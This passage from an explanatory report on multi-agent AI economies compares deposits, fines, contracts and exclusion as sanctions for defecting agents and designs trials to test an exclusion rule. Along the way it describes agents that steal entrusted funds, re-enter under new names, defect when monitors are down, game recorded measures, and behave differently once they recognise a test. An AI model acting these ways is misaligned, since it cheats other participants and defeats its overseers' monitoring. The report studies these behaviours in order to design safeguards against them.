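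| Liability of the operator | The operator | Slowly, through a court or arbitrator | Someone with authority over an operator whose identity is known |

As with exclusion, the loss deters the agent itself only if its instructions or its task give it a reason to protect the money.

### Deposits

A deposit is the quickest of these fines to collect because the platform already holds it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that deposits can be made in computing time, which an agent needs for its work, rather than cash. It also suggests escrow, where a third party holds an agent's pay until someone has checked the work. With escrow, even an agent that starts with nothing can be fined, because it can lose the pay it has just earned.

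The size of the deposit depends on how often the platform catches defectors. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, comparing digital fingerprints of the outputs almost always exposes an agent that submits a different output, but misses one whose output has the right format and a subtly wrong meaning. *AgentCity* assumes that such cheating is caught 33% to 67% of the time when other agents repeat the work and 70% to 90% of the time when a person reviews it.

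If an agent gains 8 by cheating, the deposit must exceed 12 to 24 with repeated work, or 9 to 11 with human review. No deposit is large enough with fingerprints alone.

Agents that handle other people's money need much larger deposits. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either earn a fee honestly or take part of what clients have entrusted to it and start again. A good reputation brings the agent more business, so it has more to lose by stealing, but it also has more money within reach. The deposit in their model therefore grows with the amount the agent handles.

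Suppose an agent handles 1,000 for a fee of 50 and could steal 500. Suppose also that tying up a deposit costs it 2% of the deposit per period. In a single period, stealing stops paying only when the deposit reaches about 459:

- Honest work earns 50 − 9 = 41.
- Stealing earns 500 − 459 = 41.

The deposit costs an honest agent 9 of its fee of 50, nearly a fifth. The value of future business would allow a smaller deposit, but the cost of doing the work well would require a larger one. Gatta and colleagues suggest that the platform could reduce this cost to honest agents by paying a return on deposits.

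### Payment accounts and prices

AI agents can already pay for things. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data or computation as it requests them. But an agent could avoid a fine by emptying its payment account before anyone collects. To enforce fines, someone has to either lock part of the balance as a deposit or hold the right to debit the account.

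A platform can also use the account to charge for each request. An agent that sends every request five times pays for all five, and nobody has to prove that it defected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, lists pricing and quotas among its controls for shared resources. Pricing works when the harm is easy to count, so it doesn't help much with a shared knowledge base, where the harm depends on the quality of the entries.

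### Training rewards and operator liability

Developers can penalise defection during training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices. Without a penalty, the programs learned to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues then changed the learning rule to penalise any price above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared at the highest penalties.

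Chica and colleagues could do this because they controlled the training. A platform usually doesn't control how somebody else's agent is trained, although it can send its records to the developer. The penalty also comes too late to change the agent that defected, unless that agent keeps learning while it runs.

Fining operators works better when they have agreed to rules in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations whose agents share a system agree on who is liable, who settles disputes and what evidence counts. Even then, people take time to settle a dispute, and the agents keep acting in the meantime. An operator can also run its agents through a company with almost no assets, so anyone who wins a case against that company recovers very little.

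Liability can also fall on operators that did nothing wrong. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* warns against penalising organisations for behaviour that emerged among agents without anyone programming it. It adds that harsh sanctions can make agents so cautious that they avoid useful cooperation as well as collusion.

### Contracts as agreed fines

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one wins a bonus. The prompts told each model to maximise its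 own points.

In single games with no mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games but only about 20% of the time in the public-goods game.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common:

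| Mechanism | How it works | All models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | New partners every round, with records of past moves | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | The same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players may let a third-party program choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

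Repetition worked much less well when partners changed every round, even though players could see their new partners' records. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a player that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a player that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought an agent little benefit. Adding the records of past partners' own partners made the results slightly worse.

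A contract in *CoopEval* is a fine that the players accept in advance. In the public-goods game, each of three players starts with 1 unit, and each unit contributed pays 0.5 to every player. If all three contribute, each earns 1.5, while a lone defector earns 2. If they agree that anyone who defects must pay 0.3 to each of the other two, the lone defector ends up with 1.4. Defecting then gains a player 0.5 and costs 0.6 whatever the others do, so contributing is the better choice.

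This fine destroys no money, unlike the fines in most human experiments, and nobody pays a fee to impose it. Players also know its size before they choose, which wasn't true in some experiments where language models fined one another.

Each model proposed a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to accept the winning contract. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other models did.

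Mediation can impose a penalty similar to exclusion but milder. For example, a mediator might contribute on everyone's behalf if all players hand over their decisions, and contribute nothing otherwise. A player that refuses then loses the others' contributions but stays in the game.

These results probably show contracts at their best, because the experiment's software tracked every move and transferred the points without fail. Contracts could also be lopsided. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have paid, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice".

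*CoopEval* did not test exclusion, so it cannot show whether contracts work better than exclusion. The two may also have to be used together, because an agent can refuse to sign a contract, and a group in which everyone refuses and defects is still stable. A platform can prevent this by admitting only agents that sign, so that the threat of exclusion makes the fine possible.

### Translating human sanctions

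Human law often combines fines and exclusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* gives the example of two Australian waste companies that agreed to raise prices. A court fined the companies AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million, fined their former chief executives, and banned those executives from managing corporations for five years. In public procurement, the World Bank has barred companies from its projects for periods such as two or four and a half years.

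For AI systems, the paper translates fines into lower rewards or scores, and bans into the soft and hard exclusion described earlier. It also proposes limiting an agent's abilities, such as by taking away a tool, shared memory or a communication channel. These limits can be a useful compromise when removing the agent would harm the group too much. For example, an agent that floods a service with requests could lose the ability to send them in bulk and still do its other work.

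An enforcer can also waive a fine in exchange for information. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The paper suggests similar immunity for the first AI agent to report collusion and hand over its logs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* states that "an AI is not sanctionable", and therefore cannot be accountable as an employee is. That is a statement about the agent, and many of the report's own controls work through the organisations behind it. The report divides systems by how much authority the participants share, which largely determines what sanctions are available:

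| Setting | Fines | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Pointless as a money transfer, since it would be fining itself | The organisation can restrict an agent or switch it off |
| Several organisations accept common rules | The rules can set liability and provide for automatic payments | The platform can suspend an agent |
| Agents meet on the open internet without common rules | Possible only if both sides trust someone to hold the money | Each agent can refuse to deal with another, but a defector can return under a new identity |

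### One defection, fined or excluded

The case used earlier to set the length of exclusion in the Brown game also allows a comparison with fines. It has a 99% chance of another round, and agents are sanctioned for 20% of defections and 2% of contributions. To deter defection, a sanction must make an agent lose more than 8 / 0.18 = 44.4. A fine of 45 is enough, and so is exclusion for two rounds, which makes the agent lose about 51.

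| | Fine of 45, shared among the other members | Exclusion for two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What sets its size | The platform's rule | How well the group is doing and what the agent can earn elsewhere |
| Total earnings destroyed by sanctioning a persistent defector | 0 | 70 |
| Total earnings destroyed by sanctioning a contributor | 0 | 114 |
| Deterrent effect in a known last round | Full, if the platform still holds the money | None |
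| What the platform must recognise | Which deposit belongs to the agent | The agent when it tries to return |

With fifteen contributors and one defector, the defector earns 40 a round inside the group and 5 outside. The contributors earn 30 each whether or not the defector is excluded, so excluding it lowers total earnings by 35 a round and benefits nobody directly. Excluding a contributor lowers total earnings by 57 a round, because that agent loses 27 and the other fifteen lose 2 each.

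At these error rates, mistaken exclusions would reduce the earnings of a group of sixteen contributors by about 7%. Mistaken fines would leave the group's total earnings unchanged, because each contributor would, on average, receive as much from other members' fines as it paid in its own.

However, sharing the fines gives members a motive to file false reports, because each gains 3 whenever someone else pays 45. Destroying the money removes this motive, but mistaken fines would then cost the group about 3% of its earnings, which is still less than half the cost of mistaken exclusions.

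A platform can also refund a mistaken fine, but it cannot give back two rounds that an agent missed while excluded. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper on shared resources among AI agents, argues that institutions need to make sanctions reversible as well as proportional. Refunds would be easy if the platform held a forfeited deposit until the agent's operator had had time to appeal.

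The comparison favours fines partly because excluding a free-rider from this kind of pot leaves the others no better off. Exclusion would help them if they shared a limited supply, whereas a fine leaves the defector in place. If its operator accepts losing an average of 9 a round in fines, the agent can keep defecting until the money runs out.

### Losing a deposit on exclusion

A group can exclude a defector and keep its deposit as well. The condition for deterrence becomes

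rise in the chance of a sanction × (deposit + loss from exclusion) > gain from defecting

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a similar condition in their work on colluding firms, adding fines to the expected loss from suspension. In the Brown example, the two losses together must exceed 44.4. If agents cannot change their names, one round of exclusion costs a defector about 26, so a deposit of 19 covers the rest. If a defector can return at once under a new name, exclusion costs it nothing and the deposit must be 45. The deposit must also be 45 in a known last round, because there are no later rounds to exclude a defector from.

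Requiring a deposit from each new identity solves much of the problem of free re-entry. An operator that defects ten times under ten names gains 80. If the deposit is 45 and each defection has a 20% chance of being caught, the operator forfeits two deposits on average, or 90. An entry fee of 45 would also deter it, but honest newcomers would never get that money back. With a deposit, they lose only the use of the money while they stay, plus any deposits forfeited by mistake.

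At a 2% error rate, a contributor can expect to lose one deposit by mistake every 50 rounds, so review and refunds matter more here than the cost of tying up money. The platform also has to keep the deposit after an agent leaves, for as long as it might take to discover a defection.

*BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for training groups of learning agents, links deposits to exclusion gradually. Each agent puts up a stake from its balance and loses it if a monitoring program flags the agent. Agents that are not flagged get their stake back with a reward and a share of the forfeited stakes. If an agent's balance falls below a minimum, the system permanently excludes it from influencing the training.

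An agent's balance shrinks on average if the monitor flags it more often than

largest possible reward / (stake + largest possible reward)

With a stake of 10 and a reward of at most 1, the limit is a flag rate of about 9%. An agent flagged 20% of the time will eventually run out of money, while one flagged 2% of the time will usually stay solvent, as long as its actual rewards are close to the maximum. A contributor that makes occasional mistakes therefore loses money without being excluded, while repeated defection leads to exclusion.

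*BE-CTDE* makes this work by not letting anyone top up an agent's balance. If a rich operator could keep adding money, its agent could pay the fines and keep defecting without ever reaching the minimum.

### When to use each

Exclusion is the better choice when nobody can hold or collect money but the group can still refuse to deal with a defector. It is also better when the defector keeps doing damage or its operator treats fines as a business expense. Exclusion deters only agents that expect to come back and cannot easily change their names, but it can stop damage from any agent the group is able to block.

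Fines are better than exclusion for short dealings and final rounds, where exclusion takes away little or nothing. They also suit small groups that need every contributor, and cases where a monitor's mistakes can be corrected later. A fine can also penalize an agent that would rather be excluded, such as one that finds the shared work a burden. In all these cases, fines work only if enough money to pay them is accessible before the agent defects.

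Fines and exclusion both fail if nobody can detect the defection, even with a larger deposit or a longer ban. They also fail to deter when the gain from one defection exceeds anything the agent and its operator could lose, or when neither of them responds to losses. If such an agent can also return freely under new names, exclusion won't even contain it. The group then has to limit what any agent can take or damage, through quotas, narrow permissions and human approval of large transactions.

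## Testing an exclusion rule before relying on it

None of the experiments described so far on language-model agents compared exclusion, fines and random removal in the same game. A designer can run that comparison before launch, because AI agents need no recruiting and can play hundreds of games for the cost of computing time.

### Five versions of one game

Suppose eight agents play 20 rounds with an endowment of 10 and a marginal return of 0.4. Their prompts state the full rule and the goal the agents will have in deployment. After each round the platform finds the lowest contributor, drawing lots if several tie, and sanctions that agent if it gave less than 8.

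| Version | What happens after a low contribution |
|---|---|
| No sanction | Nothing |
| Fine | The agent loses 81, which the others share |
| Exclusion | The agent misses three rounds and gets 5 in each |
| Exclusion with free re-entry | The agent may return in the next round under a new name with a clean record |
| Random exclusion | Nothing, but a lottery sometimes makes an agent miss three rounds |

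The fine equals what an agent loses by missing three rounds in a fully cooperating group, where each member earns 32 per round. At most three agents can be excluded at once, and the remaining five still face a dilemma because 5 × 0.4 is greater than 1.

Random exclusion shows what happens when a group merely gets smaller. Each random group loses a member after the same rounds as a matched group in the exclusion version, but a lottery chooses who leaves. The lottery must not depend on how much anyone contributes, because it would then be a sanction itself and couldn't serve as a control. In *Blind justice* (Fatas, Morales and Ubeda, 2010), people had a higher chance of random exclusion when their group performed badly, and cooperation rose significantly.

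An automatic exclusion rule prevents voting from affecting the comparison. In *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015), automatically excluding the lowest contributor raised people's contributions in three kinds of team production. But if members will vote or pay for sanctions in deployment, they should also do so in the trial.

The trial also needs a round in which the agents know that exclusion is impossible. In the Brown experiment the only such round was the last one, so the threat of a vote and the prospect of future rounds disappeared together. In the trial, the prompt for one round in the middle of the game should state that contributions in that round cannot lead to any sanction and that the game will then continue under the usual rule. The round chosen should differ from group to group.

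### What to measure

Contributions among the remaining members can rise without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose six agents contribute 10 each and two contribute nothing, and the platform excludes those two:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of those still in the group | 7.5 | 10 |
| Average contribution per original member | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average earnings, counting the excluded | 26.5 | 19.25 |

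A report that gave only the first row would call this a success. The trial should therefore record all three figures for every round.

The test should also record what share of exclusions hit cooperators, meaning agents that gave at least 8 according to the true log. That share depends partly on how many defectors there are. If nearly everyone contributes, most exclusions may be mistakes even though cooperators are rarely excluded. The designer therefore also needs the chance that a cooperator is excluded in any one round, which is the error rate used earlier to set the length of exclusion.

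The last measure is the average contribution in the round without sanctions, compared with the rounds just before and after it and with the same round in the groups that never had sanctions.

### What each result would mean

If contributions collapse in the announced round and recover in the next one, the agents understood the rule and contributed because of it. This is the best evidence of deterrence the trial can produce. But the same agents will probably stop contributing whenever they learn that the monitor is down, that the project is about to end or that they will not be back. So the designer should hide end dates and outages from the agents where possible, and hold a deposit for the rounds that exclusion cannot protect.

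If contributions hold up, the first thing to check is the version with no sanction. If agents contribute just as much there, they are cooperating by default and the rule adds little. Agents can keep contributing by default even when it achieves nothing. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents among five scripted partners that never contributed, so the group's target soon became unreachable. After that point, Qwen3-235B still contributed an average of 12.1 units per game and Grok 4.20 contributed 11.1.

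Contributions might also stay high in the announced round but be low in the groups without sanctions. The agents may have come to expect cooperation from one another, or they may have missed the announcement. Asking each agent in a separate call whether the round could lead to exclusion would show whether it understood the announcement. A correct answer wouldn't show that the agent used the information, since several models in Huynh and colleagues' game could identify the higher-paying choice but didn't act on it.

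The other comparisons are easier to read:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Exclusion does no better than random exclusion | Agents are not responding to the threat |
| Contributions rise among those who remain but not per original member | The rule removes defectors without deterring them |
| Free re-entry does much worse than ordinary exclusion | The rule depends on recognising agents that return |
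| Free re-entry does just as well | Agents are not weighing the loss, or have not noticed that they can avoid it |
| Fines match exclusion on contributions and beat it on earnings | Fines are better if somebody can collect them |

Nobody has been excluded yet in the opening round, so contributions in that round help separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of removing defectors. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015), a human experiment on voluntary participation, similarly tests the effect of letting people select their partners separately from the effect of letting them threaten to leave.

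### Counting groups instead of agents

Agents in a group react to one another, so one early defector in a group of eight can lead the other seven to contribute less. The eight low contributions then reflect one chance event, and treating them as independent results makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If contributions within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 32 agents in four groups provide about as much evidence as seven independent agents, according to the formula given earlier for correlated voters. If all the members of each group are copies that act alike, the 32 agents provide only as much evidence as four.

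It is safest to compare one number per group, such as its average contribution over the game. Cinyabuguma and colleagues did this with a rank test, which uses only the order of the group averages. With four groups in each version, the exclusion groups can fill four of the eight places in the ranking in 70 ways. If exclusion made no difference, all 70 would be equally likely, and only one puts every exclusion group above every other group. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1 in 70, or about 0.014.

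In the Brown groups, the results with and without expulsion did not overlap, so the published p-value of 0.0145 is, apart from rounding, the smallest the test could have produced. In four of the eight sessions, the same people played with and without expulsion. The test ignores this, but comparisons with the other four sessions gave the same p-value.

Four groups per version are too few for a trial with five versions. A designer who compares exclusion with each of the other four versions has four chances of getting a lucky result, and so should divide the usual 5% threshold by four, to 1.25%. Even if every group under exclusion did better than every group under another version, the result would not meet that threshold.

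| Groups in each version | Smallest one-sided p-value | Pairings exclusion may lose and still pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 0 of 9 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 | 1 of 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 924 | 7 of 36 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 27 of 100 |
| 20 | less than 1 in 100 billion | 138 of 400 |

The last column matters more than the tiny p-values. A pairing compares one exclusion group with one group without exclusion. With four groups in each version, the exclusion groups have to do better in almost every pairing to pass the test, so it would probably miss a useful but uneven effect. With twenty groups in each version, they can do worse in a third of the pairings and still pass. The random groups need a different test because each copies the schedule of one exclusion group, so the designer should compare each random group with the exclusion group it copies. With four such pairs, the p-value can't be lower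 than 1 in 16.

A large p-value doesn't show that a rule has no effect. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) reduced each simulated society to one value and claimed no effect only if the data ruled out any difference larger than 1 point out of 10. A designer should choose a margin like this before the trial. The margin also helps the designer avoid treating a trivial gain as important just because testing hundreds of groups made it statistically significant.

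### Varying what deployment will vary

Running a thousand groups with the same prompt still tests only that prompt. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described each of seven games in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a formula to predict a model's choices from the payoffs under some wordings, then applied it to a wording left out of the fitting. They compared it with a formula fitted directly to that wording, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

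The average gap was 0.052 for choices between lotteries but 0.464 for the public-goods game. A score between 0 and 1 based on the predictions and choices could therefore be off by as much as 0.464 on average. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the public-goods gap by only 13.5%. These were fairly weak models, and Dong and colleagues did not run the public-goods game on the one reasoning model they tested, so newer agents may be steadier. In the experiments described earlier, votes on removing a member also shifted with the wording, which is a good reason to use at least ten wordings and run every version of the game under each.

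Testing a model only with copies of itself can miss weaknesses that appear in mixed groups. In Huynh and colleagues' games, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target at the three risk levels they compared. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the final round. A trial should include both groups of copies and the mixtures likely to occur in use, and it should move models between positions so that position doesn't distort the result.

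The exclusion trial should test the effect of memory separately by giving some agents a full history and others only the current rules and their present standing. In Chen's study of group favouritism, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own side by 3.8 points more out of 10 when it could see ten rounds of history. That effect vanished when the prompt was rewritten in plain prose, so the effect of memory can depend on how the prompt is worded.

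The test should also include some false records. The platform can falsify, say, 2% of the contributions it shows to the monitor, keep the true log, and count how many cooperators the rule excludes. Finally, some games should end after a number of rounds that the agents know in advance, and others without notice.

Testing these one at a time would waste games. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) tests all 36 combinations of known or unknown endings, public or anonymous play, three models and three group make-ups. Each combination has only three games, too few for a convincing comparison between any two, but the comparison of known with unknown endings has 54 games on each side. An exclusion trial could combine model mix, ending, memory and accuracy of records in the same way. With two settings of each and ten wordings, that makes 160 games for each version of the rule, or 800 for all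 five versions.

### What a simulated society can stand in for

A group of agents can match the average human cooperation rate even when its members behave differently from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open models play a prisoner's dilemma that people had already played on a large network. They then focused on the model whose average was closest to the human one. Cooperation fell early and levelled off, as it had among people, but individual agents varied much less than people did. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest moves.

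This matters for exclusion because the rule removes whoever is at the bottom. If both sets of rates followed a bell curve, about 12% of the people but only 0.2% of the agents would fall at least 20 points below their group's average. A rule that worked at Brown by removing those well below average might have nobody to remove in a group of copies. So even if the agents matched the Brown averages, that would be poor evidence that a rule works on them as it did on students.

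Results from small groups may also be a poor guide to large ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies in advance and turn them into code. Half of the strategies were meant to be selfish and half to serve the group. In a simulated population of 512 users who copied whoever earned more, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation in the public-goods game, while groups of 64 achieved 4%.

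The marginal return changed along with group size. The pot was always doubled and then divided, so the return fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't have singled out a defector. Still, the method suits an exclusion trial. A designer could give models the rule, have them write strategies, read the code, and run it in groups of the expected size. Live agents might depart from their written strategies, so a sample of games should use live agents directly.

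Many simulations have more basic faults. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit that checked 576 studies of simulated societies against six standards, including varied agents, real interaction, memory, and prompts that don't dictate the result. At least 91% of the studies failed to meet one or more. When the auditors repeated five experiments with better designs, the original finding weakened or disappeared in four.

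One of the six standards is that agents should not recognise the experiment. Six recent models, shown only the instructions, correctly identified the purpose of 65% of the studies, and of about 91% of those using public-goods and shared-resource games. A model that recognises the game has probably been trained on reports that people contribute more under threat of expulsion and stop contributing in the last round. It could reproduce that pattern in a trial but not when it faces the same incentives at work.

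*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, and a trial of an exclusion rule is such a study. Recognising the experiment is still a problem if the deployed agents won't recognise their situation. The trial should therefore resemble the agents' actual job, using requests to a shared service instead of tokens in a pot. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices green and brown to make recognition less likely. Afterwards, the designer can ask a fresh copy of each model what it thinks the instructions are testing. If the rule works only in versions the models recognise, the result reflects their knowledge of economics.

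### Signs that the rule is failing in use

A rule that passes its trial can still fail later, as operators change their models and learn where the rule is weak. The designer can use each measure's normal range in the trial to decide, before launch, how far that measure may drift before somebody investigates.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Exclusions keep rising while other agents contribute no more | The threat has stopped deterring |
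| New accounts appear soon after exclusions and defect early | Excluded operators are coming back |
| Reviewers overturn a growing share of exclusions | The monitor is misreading contributors, or competitors are filing false reports |
| Recorded contributions rise but the service gets no better | Agents are meeting the measure without doing the work |
| Contributions drop during outages of the monitor | Only the threat sustains cooperation |
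| One model suddenly accounts for most exclusions | An update has changed its behaviour, or the monitor misreads its output |

A change of model or standing instructions is a reason to repeat the trial, even if nothing looks wrong. So is a steady fall in the number of active members, because in the game above, contributing makes the group poorer once fewer than three agents remain.

An absence of exclusions is the hardest result to interpret, because it could mean that no agents are defecting or that the monitor has stopped detecting defections. Reviewers can check a random sample of agents that the monitor has not flagged. The platform can also run a test agent that deliberately defects in amounts too small to do harm. If the monitor caught a fifth of defections in the trial and still works as well, it has only about a 1% chance of missing 20 independent test defections in a row.
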